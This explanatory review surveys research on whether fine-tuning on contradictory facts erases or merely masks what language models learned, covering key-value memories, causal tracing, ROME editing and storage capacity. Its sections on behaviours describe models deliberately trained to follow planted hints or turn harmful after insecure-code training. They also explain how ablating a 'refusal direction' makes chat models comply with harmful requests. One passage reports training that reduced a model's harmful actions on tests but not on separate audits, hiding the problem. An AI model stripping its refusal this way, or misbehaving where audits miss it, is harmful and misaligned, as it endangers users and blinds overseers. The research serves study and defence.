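# Parametric memory in language models: whether contradictory training removes earlier knowledge and behaviour or masks it

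## What it means for training to displace something a model has learned

A large language model is a program that continues text, and what it has learned from its training text is stored in a very large set of numbers called weights. Further training changes those numbers, which can change what the model states as fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, took a model that gave 350 °F as the usual temperature for baking a cake and trained it on thousands of generated documents that all treated 450 °F as correct. Afterwards the model gave 450 °F and tended to use the new figure in related tasks too, such as writing code for a smart oven.

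After training on the false claim of 450 °F, the model's old answer of 350 °F may remain in the weights, outweighed by something the new training added, or it may be partly or completely gone. A second model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the same claim provides weak evidence that the old answer remains. In a long stretch of written reasoning, it mentioned 350 °F as common advice before settling on 450 °F, but the generated training documents may themselves have mentioned 350 °F as advice to abandon. Researchers disagree about which description fits, and much of the disagreement is about how models store and produce text.

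### How a model learns and produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking one, appending it and repeating the process. The probability of a whole passage, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, is the product of these steps:

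P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. At each position the training program computes a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the next token is "350" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The program then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is gradient descent, and one step of it is

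θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The weights themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Nobody assigns a fact to a place among them. Any arrangement that lowers the loss will do.

Developers do most of this work in pre-training, on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it follows the same rule. The loss on the cake documents falls when "450" gains probability in the right places, and because probabilities add up to one, "350" has to lose some. But the loss does not reward clearing the weights that produced the old answer. Gradient descent makes whatever change lowers the loss, which may or may not alter those weights.

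Slocum and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry of a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows hold 256,000 between them. Anyone who has kept the parts separate can remove BA and recover the old model exactly, but this only restores a saved copy and does not show what the combined weights can still produce. A small update also does not guarantee small side effects. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model of 205 million weights on mathematical text and found that it learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old with LoRA than with ordinary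 fine-tuning.

Most leading language models are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in terms of a residual stream. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector starts a running total at that token's position. Layers of two kinds then alternate. Attention layers move information between positions: at the end of "Bake the cake at", an attention layer can bring in information from "cake". Feed-forward layers, usually called MLP layers, work on each position separately, and many researchers regard them as the main store of facts. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so that for the block numbered ℓ

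hℓ = hℓ₋₁ + (attention output) + (MLP output)

After the last block, the model rescales (normalizes) the vector, and a final matrix converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream persists there unless a later layer actively deletes it. A later layer can therefore cancel or outweigh what an earlier layer supplied, such as 350 °F, without any change to the earlier layer's weights.

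### Parametric memory, facts and behaviours

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. Parametric memory is therefore what a model can produce from its weights alone. A prompt can contradict this memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that first named a false capital for a country (London for Poland, say) and then asked for the capital. The models gave the memorised answer about 30% of the time on average. Changing only the wording of the question could shift that share by tens of percentage points within a single model.

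When a model follows a false sentence in its prompt, its weights don't change, and a model that had learned "Warsaw" can give that answer again once the sentence is removed. So a model can give a new answer while it still holds the old one. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so afterwards the model may no longer hold the old answer.

A model's weights can hold facts and behaviours. A fact links a subject and a relation to an answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Marie Curie discovered", which leads to "radium" until an edit makes it lead to "krypton". A behaviour is a regular way of responding across many prompts. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of model organism, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault so that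 they can test remedies. One kind followed planted hints. If the prompt claimed that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as (E), it tended to choose (E) even when (E) was wrong. The other kind was fine-tuned only on insecure code, yet it gave harmful replies to unrelated messages, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who felt bored.

A behaviour can be harder to contradict than a fact. For the hint-following model, He and colleagues could write training examples that paired a misleading hint with the right answer. The model trained on insecure code had no such trigger, so they used general safety data instead.

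### Direct contradiction and interference

The cake documents are a case of direct contradiction, in which new training gives a different answer for the same subject and relation or, for behaviours, a different response to the same kind of prompt. Interference is damage to old knowledge from training on facts that do not contradict it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that after a model had learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. In their main experiment, accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the training set held only familiar facts, accuracy stayed level. The resemblance between new and familiar subjects seems to have mattered more than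 the number of new facts, since invented subjects named with random codes caused almost no forgetting even at a million new facts.

Training on contradictory facts can also damage unrelated knowledge. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained models of the GPT-2 and GPT-J families on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the second batch contradicted what the models had learned, they also lost unrelated facts. Purely new facts did much less harm, which is somewhat at odds with the Bergadena result. Kaplan and colleagues used eight times as many new facts, which may explain part of the difference, and Clemente and colleagues note that they had too little data to strain the larger models.

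Interference experiments measure what happens to knowledge that the new training does not address. They can show how teaching a model about Bergadena affects its knowledge of Milan, but not how teaching it that Milan is in Greece would affect that knowledge. Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from such experiments, so it bears on direct contradiction only by analogy.

### Masking and removal

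Training masks old content if the content stays in the weights but no longer determines the output. It removes the content if restoring it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never learned it.

A recovery test is any procedure that tries to bring back an old answer or behaviour. It needs a comparison with a model that never learned the content. Enough examples can teach a model that cakes bake at 350 °F, so the return of an old answer proves little by itself. But if ten examples restore the answer and a model that never saw the fact needs a thousand, some of the earlier learning survived. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) makes such a comparison, using a model whose knowledge of Harry Potter sits in a component that its developers can switch off. With the component off, the model matched a retrained one on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions.

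Some researchers use a more lenient standard for erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger can bring it out, and as erased if none can, even if light fine-tuning would restore some of it. By the stricter standard, knowledge that returns that easily was still at least partly there. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, includes a middle level between suppressed output and true forgetting, in which training has weakened the internal trace of the knowledge without destroying it.

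Asking the model again cannot distinguish these cases. If "350" and "450" are the only candidate answers and their final scores are 8 and 2, softmax makes the ratio of their probabilities e⁸⁻², or about 400 to 1 in favour of 350. Training could reverse those odds by raising "450" to 14 and leaving "350" at 8, or by lowering "350" to −4 and leaving "450" at 2. The user would see the same answer, given with the same confidence, in both cases. Seeing the scores would not be enough either, because a low score for "350" could mean that the early layers contribute nothing to it or that a late layer subtracts what they still contribute. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a similar point in terms of information theory, that the final readout governs how much of a secret shows in the output, while the layers beneath it govern how much remains inside.

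Whether knowledge appears lost can also depend on when the model is tested. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. In one version of the experiment, recall of a group of the old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although the fine-tuning data contained only the new people throughout. The old facts must have survived the collapse, but an accuracy test at the low point would have counted them as lost.

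### Three views, and why the answer matters

On the masking view, training leaves the old content in place and adds something that overrides it. Holmov and colleagues argue that this happens in knowledge editing, which alters a chosen fact by making a calculated change to a few weight matrices. They restored most of the original answers by switching off a small share of the edited weights.

On the overwriting view, a model's weights can store only a limited amount, so new content replaces some of the old. Marek and colleagues argue that this happens in models close to their capacity, such as a small model trained on a very large amount of text.

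The mixed view is that training both masks and removes earlier knowledge, at different speeds. Palit and colleagues describe a fast, reversible shift that makes many old facts inaccessible at once, and a slow, lasting erosion of individual facts.

Holmov and colleagues used editing to study direct contradiction, while the other two groups studied interference, so each group could be right about the case it studied.

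Masking may be enough for someone correcting a model's errors, provided that the correction holds however the question is phrased and extends to whatever follows from the corrected fact. Edits often fail to extend to those implications. Holmov and colleagues attribute this failure to masking, since an edit that only suppresses the old fact does not update the facts connected with it.

Deleting private or dangerous knowledge has to meet a stricter standard, at least when outsiders can download the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall such open-weight models and that their safeguards are easier to remove. Anyone with the weights can try any method of recovering the knowledge, including more fine-tuning. Unlearning, or training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge, would then have to come close to removing it. If people can reach a model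 only through prompts, masking the knowledge might be enough, as long as the mask withstands prompting.

Training against bad behaviour can improve a model's test results and little else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sometimes took harmful actions in staged ethical dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well cut the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%, and examples that included the assistant's ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. But the paper warns that training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, and so made the problem harder to detect. Later training can also undo a remedy. When He and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers, the share of right answers that a planted hint could overturn fell from 70% to 6% in one model, but they found that this method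 often leaves a fault that is easy to reactivate.

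## How facts and behaviours are stored in the weights

Contradictory training can remove a fact only by changing the weights that produce it. Researchers have looked for these weights mainly in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a simple function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the two matrices together work as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

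FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector that reaches the layer from the residual stream, K is the first matrix, V is the second, and f is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row kᵢ of K is a key, and the matching row vᵢ of V is its value. The same computation is then a weighted sum of values:

FF(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The product x · kᵢ is large when x points in much the same direction as the key. If it is 3, the layer adds three times vᵢ to the residual stream. If it is −2, ReLU sets it to zero and vᵢ contributes nothing. On this reading, a key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value makes certain next tokens more likely.

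Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled 160 keys and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the passages often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a meaning. For example, one key responded to passages that ended partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

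The evidence about values was weaker. To read a value, the researchers multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token. They then checked whether the top-scoring token matched the next word in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but in higher layers they matched for up to 3.5% of pairs, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every single pair. A fact is therefore more likely to depend on many pairs than on one.

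Later researchers have kept this interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and reaches the conclusion in its title. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks trained to split a model's internal activity into readable parts. Palit and colleagues used a small key-value memory, with subjects as keys and answers as values, to explain why old facts can vanish and return during fine-tuning.

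### How a model recalls one fact

A key-value memory explains how one layer can respond to a pattern, but recalling a fact takes many layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces this process in GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple".

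The process starts at the last token of the subject, "Music", where early MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the vector. Each position receives information only from earlier ones, and "is owned by" comes later, so the model cannot yet select the relevant fact and gathers many associations at once. When the researchers converted such a vector for "Iron Man" into token scores, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the early MLP layers' contributions in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words among the top tokens by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for the attention layers' contributions.

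The model then has to combine the relation and the subject at the last position, where it predicts the next token. To find out when this happens, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

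Finally, attention layers pick out the answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token for 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention layers did more than copy, because the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector's ranking of tokens. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) already linked the subject to the answer, so some factual knowledge is stored in the attention layers as well.

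These figures partly depend on converting intermediate vectors into token scores, which is only approximate, especially in early layers. But the broad sequence matters for contradictory training. If a developer trains the model to say that Sony owns Beats Music, the training could change what the early layers supply about Beats Music, or only what the later attention layers extract. In the second case, the early layers would still supply "Apple".

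### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the internal states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. The method compares three runs of the model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every layer and position.
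2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but replace one vector, at one layer and position, with its saved copy from the clean run. The rest of the computation then continues as usual.

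If restoring that one vector brings "Seattle" back, the vector must carry much of the information that the answer depends on. Two differences in the probability of the right answer put numbers on this:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.401, its indirect effect would be 0.4.

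Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Vectors near the end of the computation also had large effects, as expected, because by then they carry the answer.

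From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties when the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact. The 2023 experiments on recall broadly supported the role of MLP layers but suggested a larger role for the earliest ones and for attention.

### The ROME update

Causal tracing shows where information passes while a model runs, which is not quite the same as where the weights store it. To test storage more directly, Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which edits one matrix in one MLP layer. They reasoned that if the layer works as a memory, they should be able to write a new fact into it by calculation.

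ROME changes the layer's second matrix. In this method a key is the whole list of coefficients mᵢ that enter the matrix, whereas the 2020 account gave each coefficient a key of its own. The update is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

with

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the second matrix before the edit, and Ŵ is the same matrix afterwards.
- k\* is the key for the subject, such as the Space Needle.
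- v\* is the value that the layer should return for that key, chosen so that the model gives the new answer, such as "Paris".
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are now the keys that the layer already uses. The researchers estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that many other keys share.
- Λ is the gap between the wanted output, v\*, and the present output, Wk\*, divided by a single number that sets the scale.
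- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* shows why this works. The denominator of Λ cancels, leaving

Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is close to zero when k has little in common with k\*. The update has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. In GPT-2 XL the matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so 8,000 numbers specify the change to all of its roughly 10 million entries.

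The researchers calculated k\* by placing the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the keys at the subject's last token. They then kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to search for v\*, a vector that would make the model predict the new answer while largely preserving its continuations of "Space Needle is a". This second requirement was meant to stop the edit from changing the model's information about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

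On a standard set of questions, copies of GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. On a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without changing answers about other subjects, while the rival methods did poorly on one or the other. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts. However, the formula guarantees only that the edited layer returns v\* for k\*. Every other layer keeps its old weights, and Holmov and colleagues argue that the old fact survives the edit.

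### The dispute over localisation

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the place that tracing identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it with ROME at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

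Tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that are usually edited, 4 to 9, yet edits within that range succeeded.

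Hase and colleagues found that knowing where tracing had placed a fact hardly helped to predict which layer to edit. This could be partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was much the same with paraphrased prompts, other editing methods, a different way of locating facts, and edits that only lowered the probability of the true answer without inserting a new one. Tracing was most useful for an artificial task closely modelled on tracing itself, where it explained only about 3% more of the variation. The experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models could differ.

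Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think that tracing shows where a running model carries information about the answer, but not where a change to the weights would best redirect the output. This weakens the argument that Meng and colleagues drew from ROME. A successful edit does not prove that the edited layer held the old fact, and it could leave the weights that did hold it unchanged.

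Other evidence suggests that models have more than one route to a fact. Holmov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) on self-repair: when researchers disabled a layer, later layers increased their contributions and partly restored the output. They also cite Bayazit and colleagues (2024), who found that small sets of weights spread across several layers maintain particular facts. This redundancy makes it harder to show that a fact is gone, since a model can lose one route and still have another. It also makes the success of ROME puzzling. Holmov and colleagues explain it by proposing that the edited layer writes a signal so strong that it outweighs the other routes.

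Attention layers can also store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with no MLP layers on invented biographies. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, these models stored as much for their size as ordinary ones. With 100 presentations, they stored less than ordinary models by a factor of more than 1.5. MLP layers therefore seem to learn facts faster. The division of labour in GPT-2 and GPT-J may reflect this difference in speed, and models with other designs or training may not share it.

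### How much a model can store

A model can store only a limited number of facts, however it arranges them. Researchers usually express this limit in bits per parameter. A parameter is a single weight, and a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Researchers measure the limit by training models on random data, which has no patterns to infer it from, so the model has to memorise all of it.

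Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and pronoun. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so specifying one takes log₂(2 × 10¹⁴), or about 47.6 bits. After training, the researchers used the model's loss to work out how much of this information it had stored. In simplified form, their measure is

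bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L₁) + (log₂ S₀ − L₂)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P is the number of parameters. L₁ and L₂ are the model's average losses, in bits, on a person's name and attributes. A model that recalls every attribute with certainty has an L₂ of zero and gets credit for all 47.6 bits per person. One that guesses at random has an L₂ of 47.6 and gets none.

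Across models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best results were consistently at least 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the attributes, excluding names, of about 290 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

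The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from training with 1,000 presentations of each fact. With 100 presentations, capacity fell to about 1 bit. Mixing in seven times as much useless text cut the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of 2. A real model trained on web pages may therefore store far fewer facts than its size would allow.

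Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher estimate with simpler data. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. They measured how much a model had memorised by calculating how many fewer bits it would take to write down the training data with the model's help than without it. This amount rose as the training set grew and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

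For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the plateau was about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Models averaged 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added very little capacity. At the paper's main figure of 3.6, a model with 7 billion parameters would have a capacity of about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. Part of the gap between this and the earlier estimate may come from the data, since a model that learns biographies also has to learn the sentences around the facts. Both estimates are extrapolations at this size. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of up to about 20 million parameters.

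A model's storage capacity can fall below the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that researchers now often quote. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the same method to two-layer transformers that had to learn a random label for each short input, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorising also took much longer as a model filled up, so new facts can become hard to store well before it is full. According to their fitted curve, a dataset that takes up half of a model's capacity needs about 85 times as many passes as one that takes up a tenth.

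Evidence from full-sized models is less direct. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions of increasing obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did not do noticeably better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning at a given size has improved quickly. This fits the idea that facts take up space in the weights that better training cannot easily reduce, but the study did not measure that space in bits.

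Limited capacity is unlikely to make a model erase an old fact when it learns a single correction. Li points out that a founding year takes about 9 bits to specify once the plausible range has narrowed to 500 years. A model with room for billions of bits can store both the old year and the new one. Space becomes a serious constraint only when the new material is very large or the model is nearly full. Marek and colleagues argue that in that case the model has to forget something to learn anything new.

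### Behaviours as directions

A fact has a subject that can serve as a key for retrieving it, but a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests applies to many subjects. Researchers have therefore looked for a feature inside the model that is shared by the prompts that trigger the behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a feature in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

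They recorded residual-stream vectors while a model read harmful instructions, and again while it read harmless ones. Subtracting the average of the harmless set from the average of the harmful set gave a vector r, which points in the direction that separates the two. They then removed this direction from every vector h in the residual stream, at all layers and positions:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and r̂ᵀh is the amount of h that lies along r̂. If that amount is 5, the formula subtracts 5 units of r̂ and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Removing this direction made the models comply with most harmful instructions, while adding r made them refuse harmless ones.

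The same change can be made permanent by editing the weights. If W is any matrix that writes to the residual stream, replacing it with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

prevents it from writing anything along r̂. As with ROME, a simple calculation changes what the model does, but this one affects a whole class of prompts at once.

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, much like the model He and colleagues trained on insecure code. They used a direction taken from one such model to reduce harmful behaviour in others trained on different data. But Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, found several independent directions that control refusal, so a single direction may be enough to switch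 refusal off without being the only one involved.

Directions are relevant to facts as well as behaviours. Palit and colleagues describe a fast, reversible shift that moves the vectors for many old facts in the same direction. In a pretrained model, removing one direction from each weight update restored those facts.

A direction also explains only part of a behaviour. It might determine whether a model follows a planted hint, but the model still has to read from the prompt whether the hint points to answer (B) or (E). And r describes the model's activity, not the weights that produce it. Some weights must detect that a request is harmful and produce activity along r, and others must turn that activity into a refusal. Training a model to stop refusing might destroy the weights that detect harmful requests, or leave them intact and break their link to r. Removing r shows only that refusal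 depends on it, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

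## What training on a contradictory fact does to the weights

### One matrix and two facts

A matrix with four entries is enough to show how a contradiction can change stored facts. Suppose it stores two facts whose answer is Paris: the capital of France, and the city where the Louvre stands. Two vectors stand for the possible answers:

Paris = (1, 0)  Rome = (0, 1)

Each fact also has a key, the vector that reaches the matrix when a prompt asks about it:

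k₁ = (1, 0) for the capital of France

k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for the Louvre

Both keys have length one. Their overlap, k₁ · k₂, is 0.6, which makes them fairly similar. The matrix has to turn both keys into (1, 0), and this one does, where each inner bracket is a row:

W = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0]]

For k₁, the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. For k₂, it gives 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. The second row gives 0 for both.

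Now a developer trains the matrix to answer "Rome" for the capital of France. The error at k₁ is the wanted output minus the present one, (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The smallest change to W that corrects it is this error, as a column, multiplied by the key, as a row:

ΔW = (v − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ = [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], where v = (0, 1)

W′ = W + ΔW = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0]]

Gradient descent on the squared error for this one fact converges to the same matrix, because each step also adds a column vector times the row vector k₁ᵀ.

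The new matrix sends k₁ to (0, 1), as intended. But it sends k₂ to (0.5 × 0.8, 1 × 0.6) = (0.4, 0.6), so Rome now outscores Paris for the Louvre as well, although no training example mentioned the Louvre.

Whether a neighbouring fact flips depends on how much its key overlaps with the changed key. If its output starts at (1, 0) and the overlap is c, the output ends at (1, 0) + c(−1, 1) = (1 − c, c), so the fact flips only if c is above 0.5. With an overlap of 0.3, the Louvre's output would be (0.7, 0.3) and the answer would still be Paris. But Paris's lead would shrink from 1 to 0.4, and another correction of the same size and overlap would flip the answer. With these two keys, the C⁻¹ term in the ROME formula would keep the Louvre's output at exactly (1, 0), but the matrix would change somewhat more.

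W′ no longer holds the old answer for the capital of France. The key k₁ selects only the first column of the matrix, and training replaced that whole column. If the first column had originally been (0, 0), with no link between France and Paris, the same training would have produced the same W′. No recovery test on W′ could show whether the link had ever existed, so training removed it in the strict sense.

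### How far the damage spreads

Kaplan and colleagues use much the same algebra to explain why learning about the invented city of Bergadena damaged a model's knowledge of Milan. They treat all of the model's stored facts as one large matrix. Each subject's internal vector is a key, and each answer has a direction u in the model's output matrix. One small training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of any answer y for another subject h by

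δ = η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ρ

Here η is the step size, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, as in k₁ · k₂, and ρ is the overlap between the keys of j and h. The vector ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer for subject j. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two cities' keys.

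To get from one step to a whole training set, Kaplan and colleagues add up the pushes from M new facts and treat their fluctuations as random. The result is a forgetting law:

P(forget h) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

- g is a function that falls as its input rises.
- m is the margin, meaning the right answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning.
- S is the sum of the squared overlaps between h and the new subjects, which equals M times their average.
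- d is the number of entries in a key.

A fact is safer if the model knows it confidently, and at greater risk if it has many close neighbours in the training set. The law squares the overlaps, so halving every overlap protects a fact as much as cutting the number of new facts to a quarter.

The experiments fit this pattern. Kaplan and colleagues built four sets of 10,000 invented places whose names resembled real cities to different degrees. Before fine-tuning, the average similarity between the model's internal vectors for these names and those for real cities was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. After training, accuracy on familiar facts fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 percentage points. With a million of the most city-like names, it fell by 39 points. Using real countries, invented countries or random codes as the answers made little difference. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the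 model had known less reliably, compared with 13 on the others, as the margin term predicts. The law rests on several simplifications. It is only a guide to which facts will lose the most accuracy and is not meant to predict exact rates.

The law does not cover the contradicted fact itself, because it describes subjects that the training data leave out. If the new fact has the same subject as the old one, the overlap is 1, and every training step pushes the score in the same direction until the new answer scores higher than the old one. The law omits this steady push and keeps only the random fluctuations, which is reasonable for Milan when the training data concern Bergadena, but the steady push is nearly the whole effect on a fact that the training contradicts.

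The one-step formula still applies to the contradicted fact's neighbours, and it suggests that a contradiction could do them more harm than a new fact would. Before a model learns about Bergadena, it has no strong view of the country, so ū is a blend of many answers. Before a model learns that the capital of France is Rome, it is confident of Paris, so ū is close to the direction for Paris. The first steps then subtract Paris as well as adding Rome. If the answer directions are at right angles, a neighbour such as the Louvre loses the following amount of its lead at each step:

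ηρ(1 + p_old − p_new)

The two probabilities are the model's current probabilities for the old and new answers to the fact being trained. When training on a contradiction begins, p_old is near 1 and the bracket is near 2. For a wholly new fact, both probabilities are small and the bracket is near 1. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this consequence of their formula. It could partly explain why contradictory facts did more damage than new ones in the GPT-2 models that Clemente and colleagues trained, but it applies only to neighbours that share the old answer.

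The theory also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but Palit and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves the vectors for many old facts together. It models all storage as a single matrix, which leaves out the possibility that one part of a model forgets a fact while another part keeps it. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the errors they measured may come from damaged recall rather than lost knowledge.

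### Two pathways and one output

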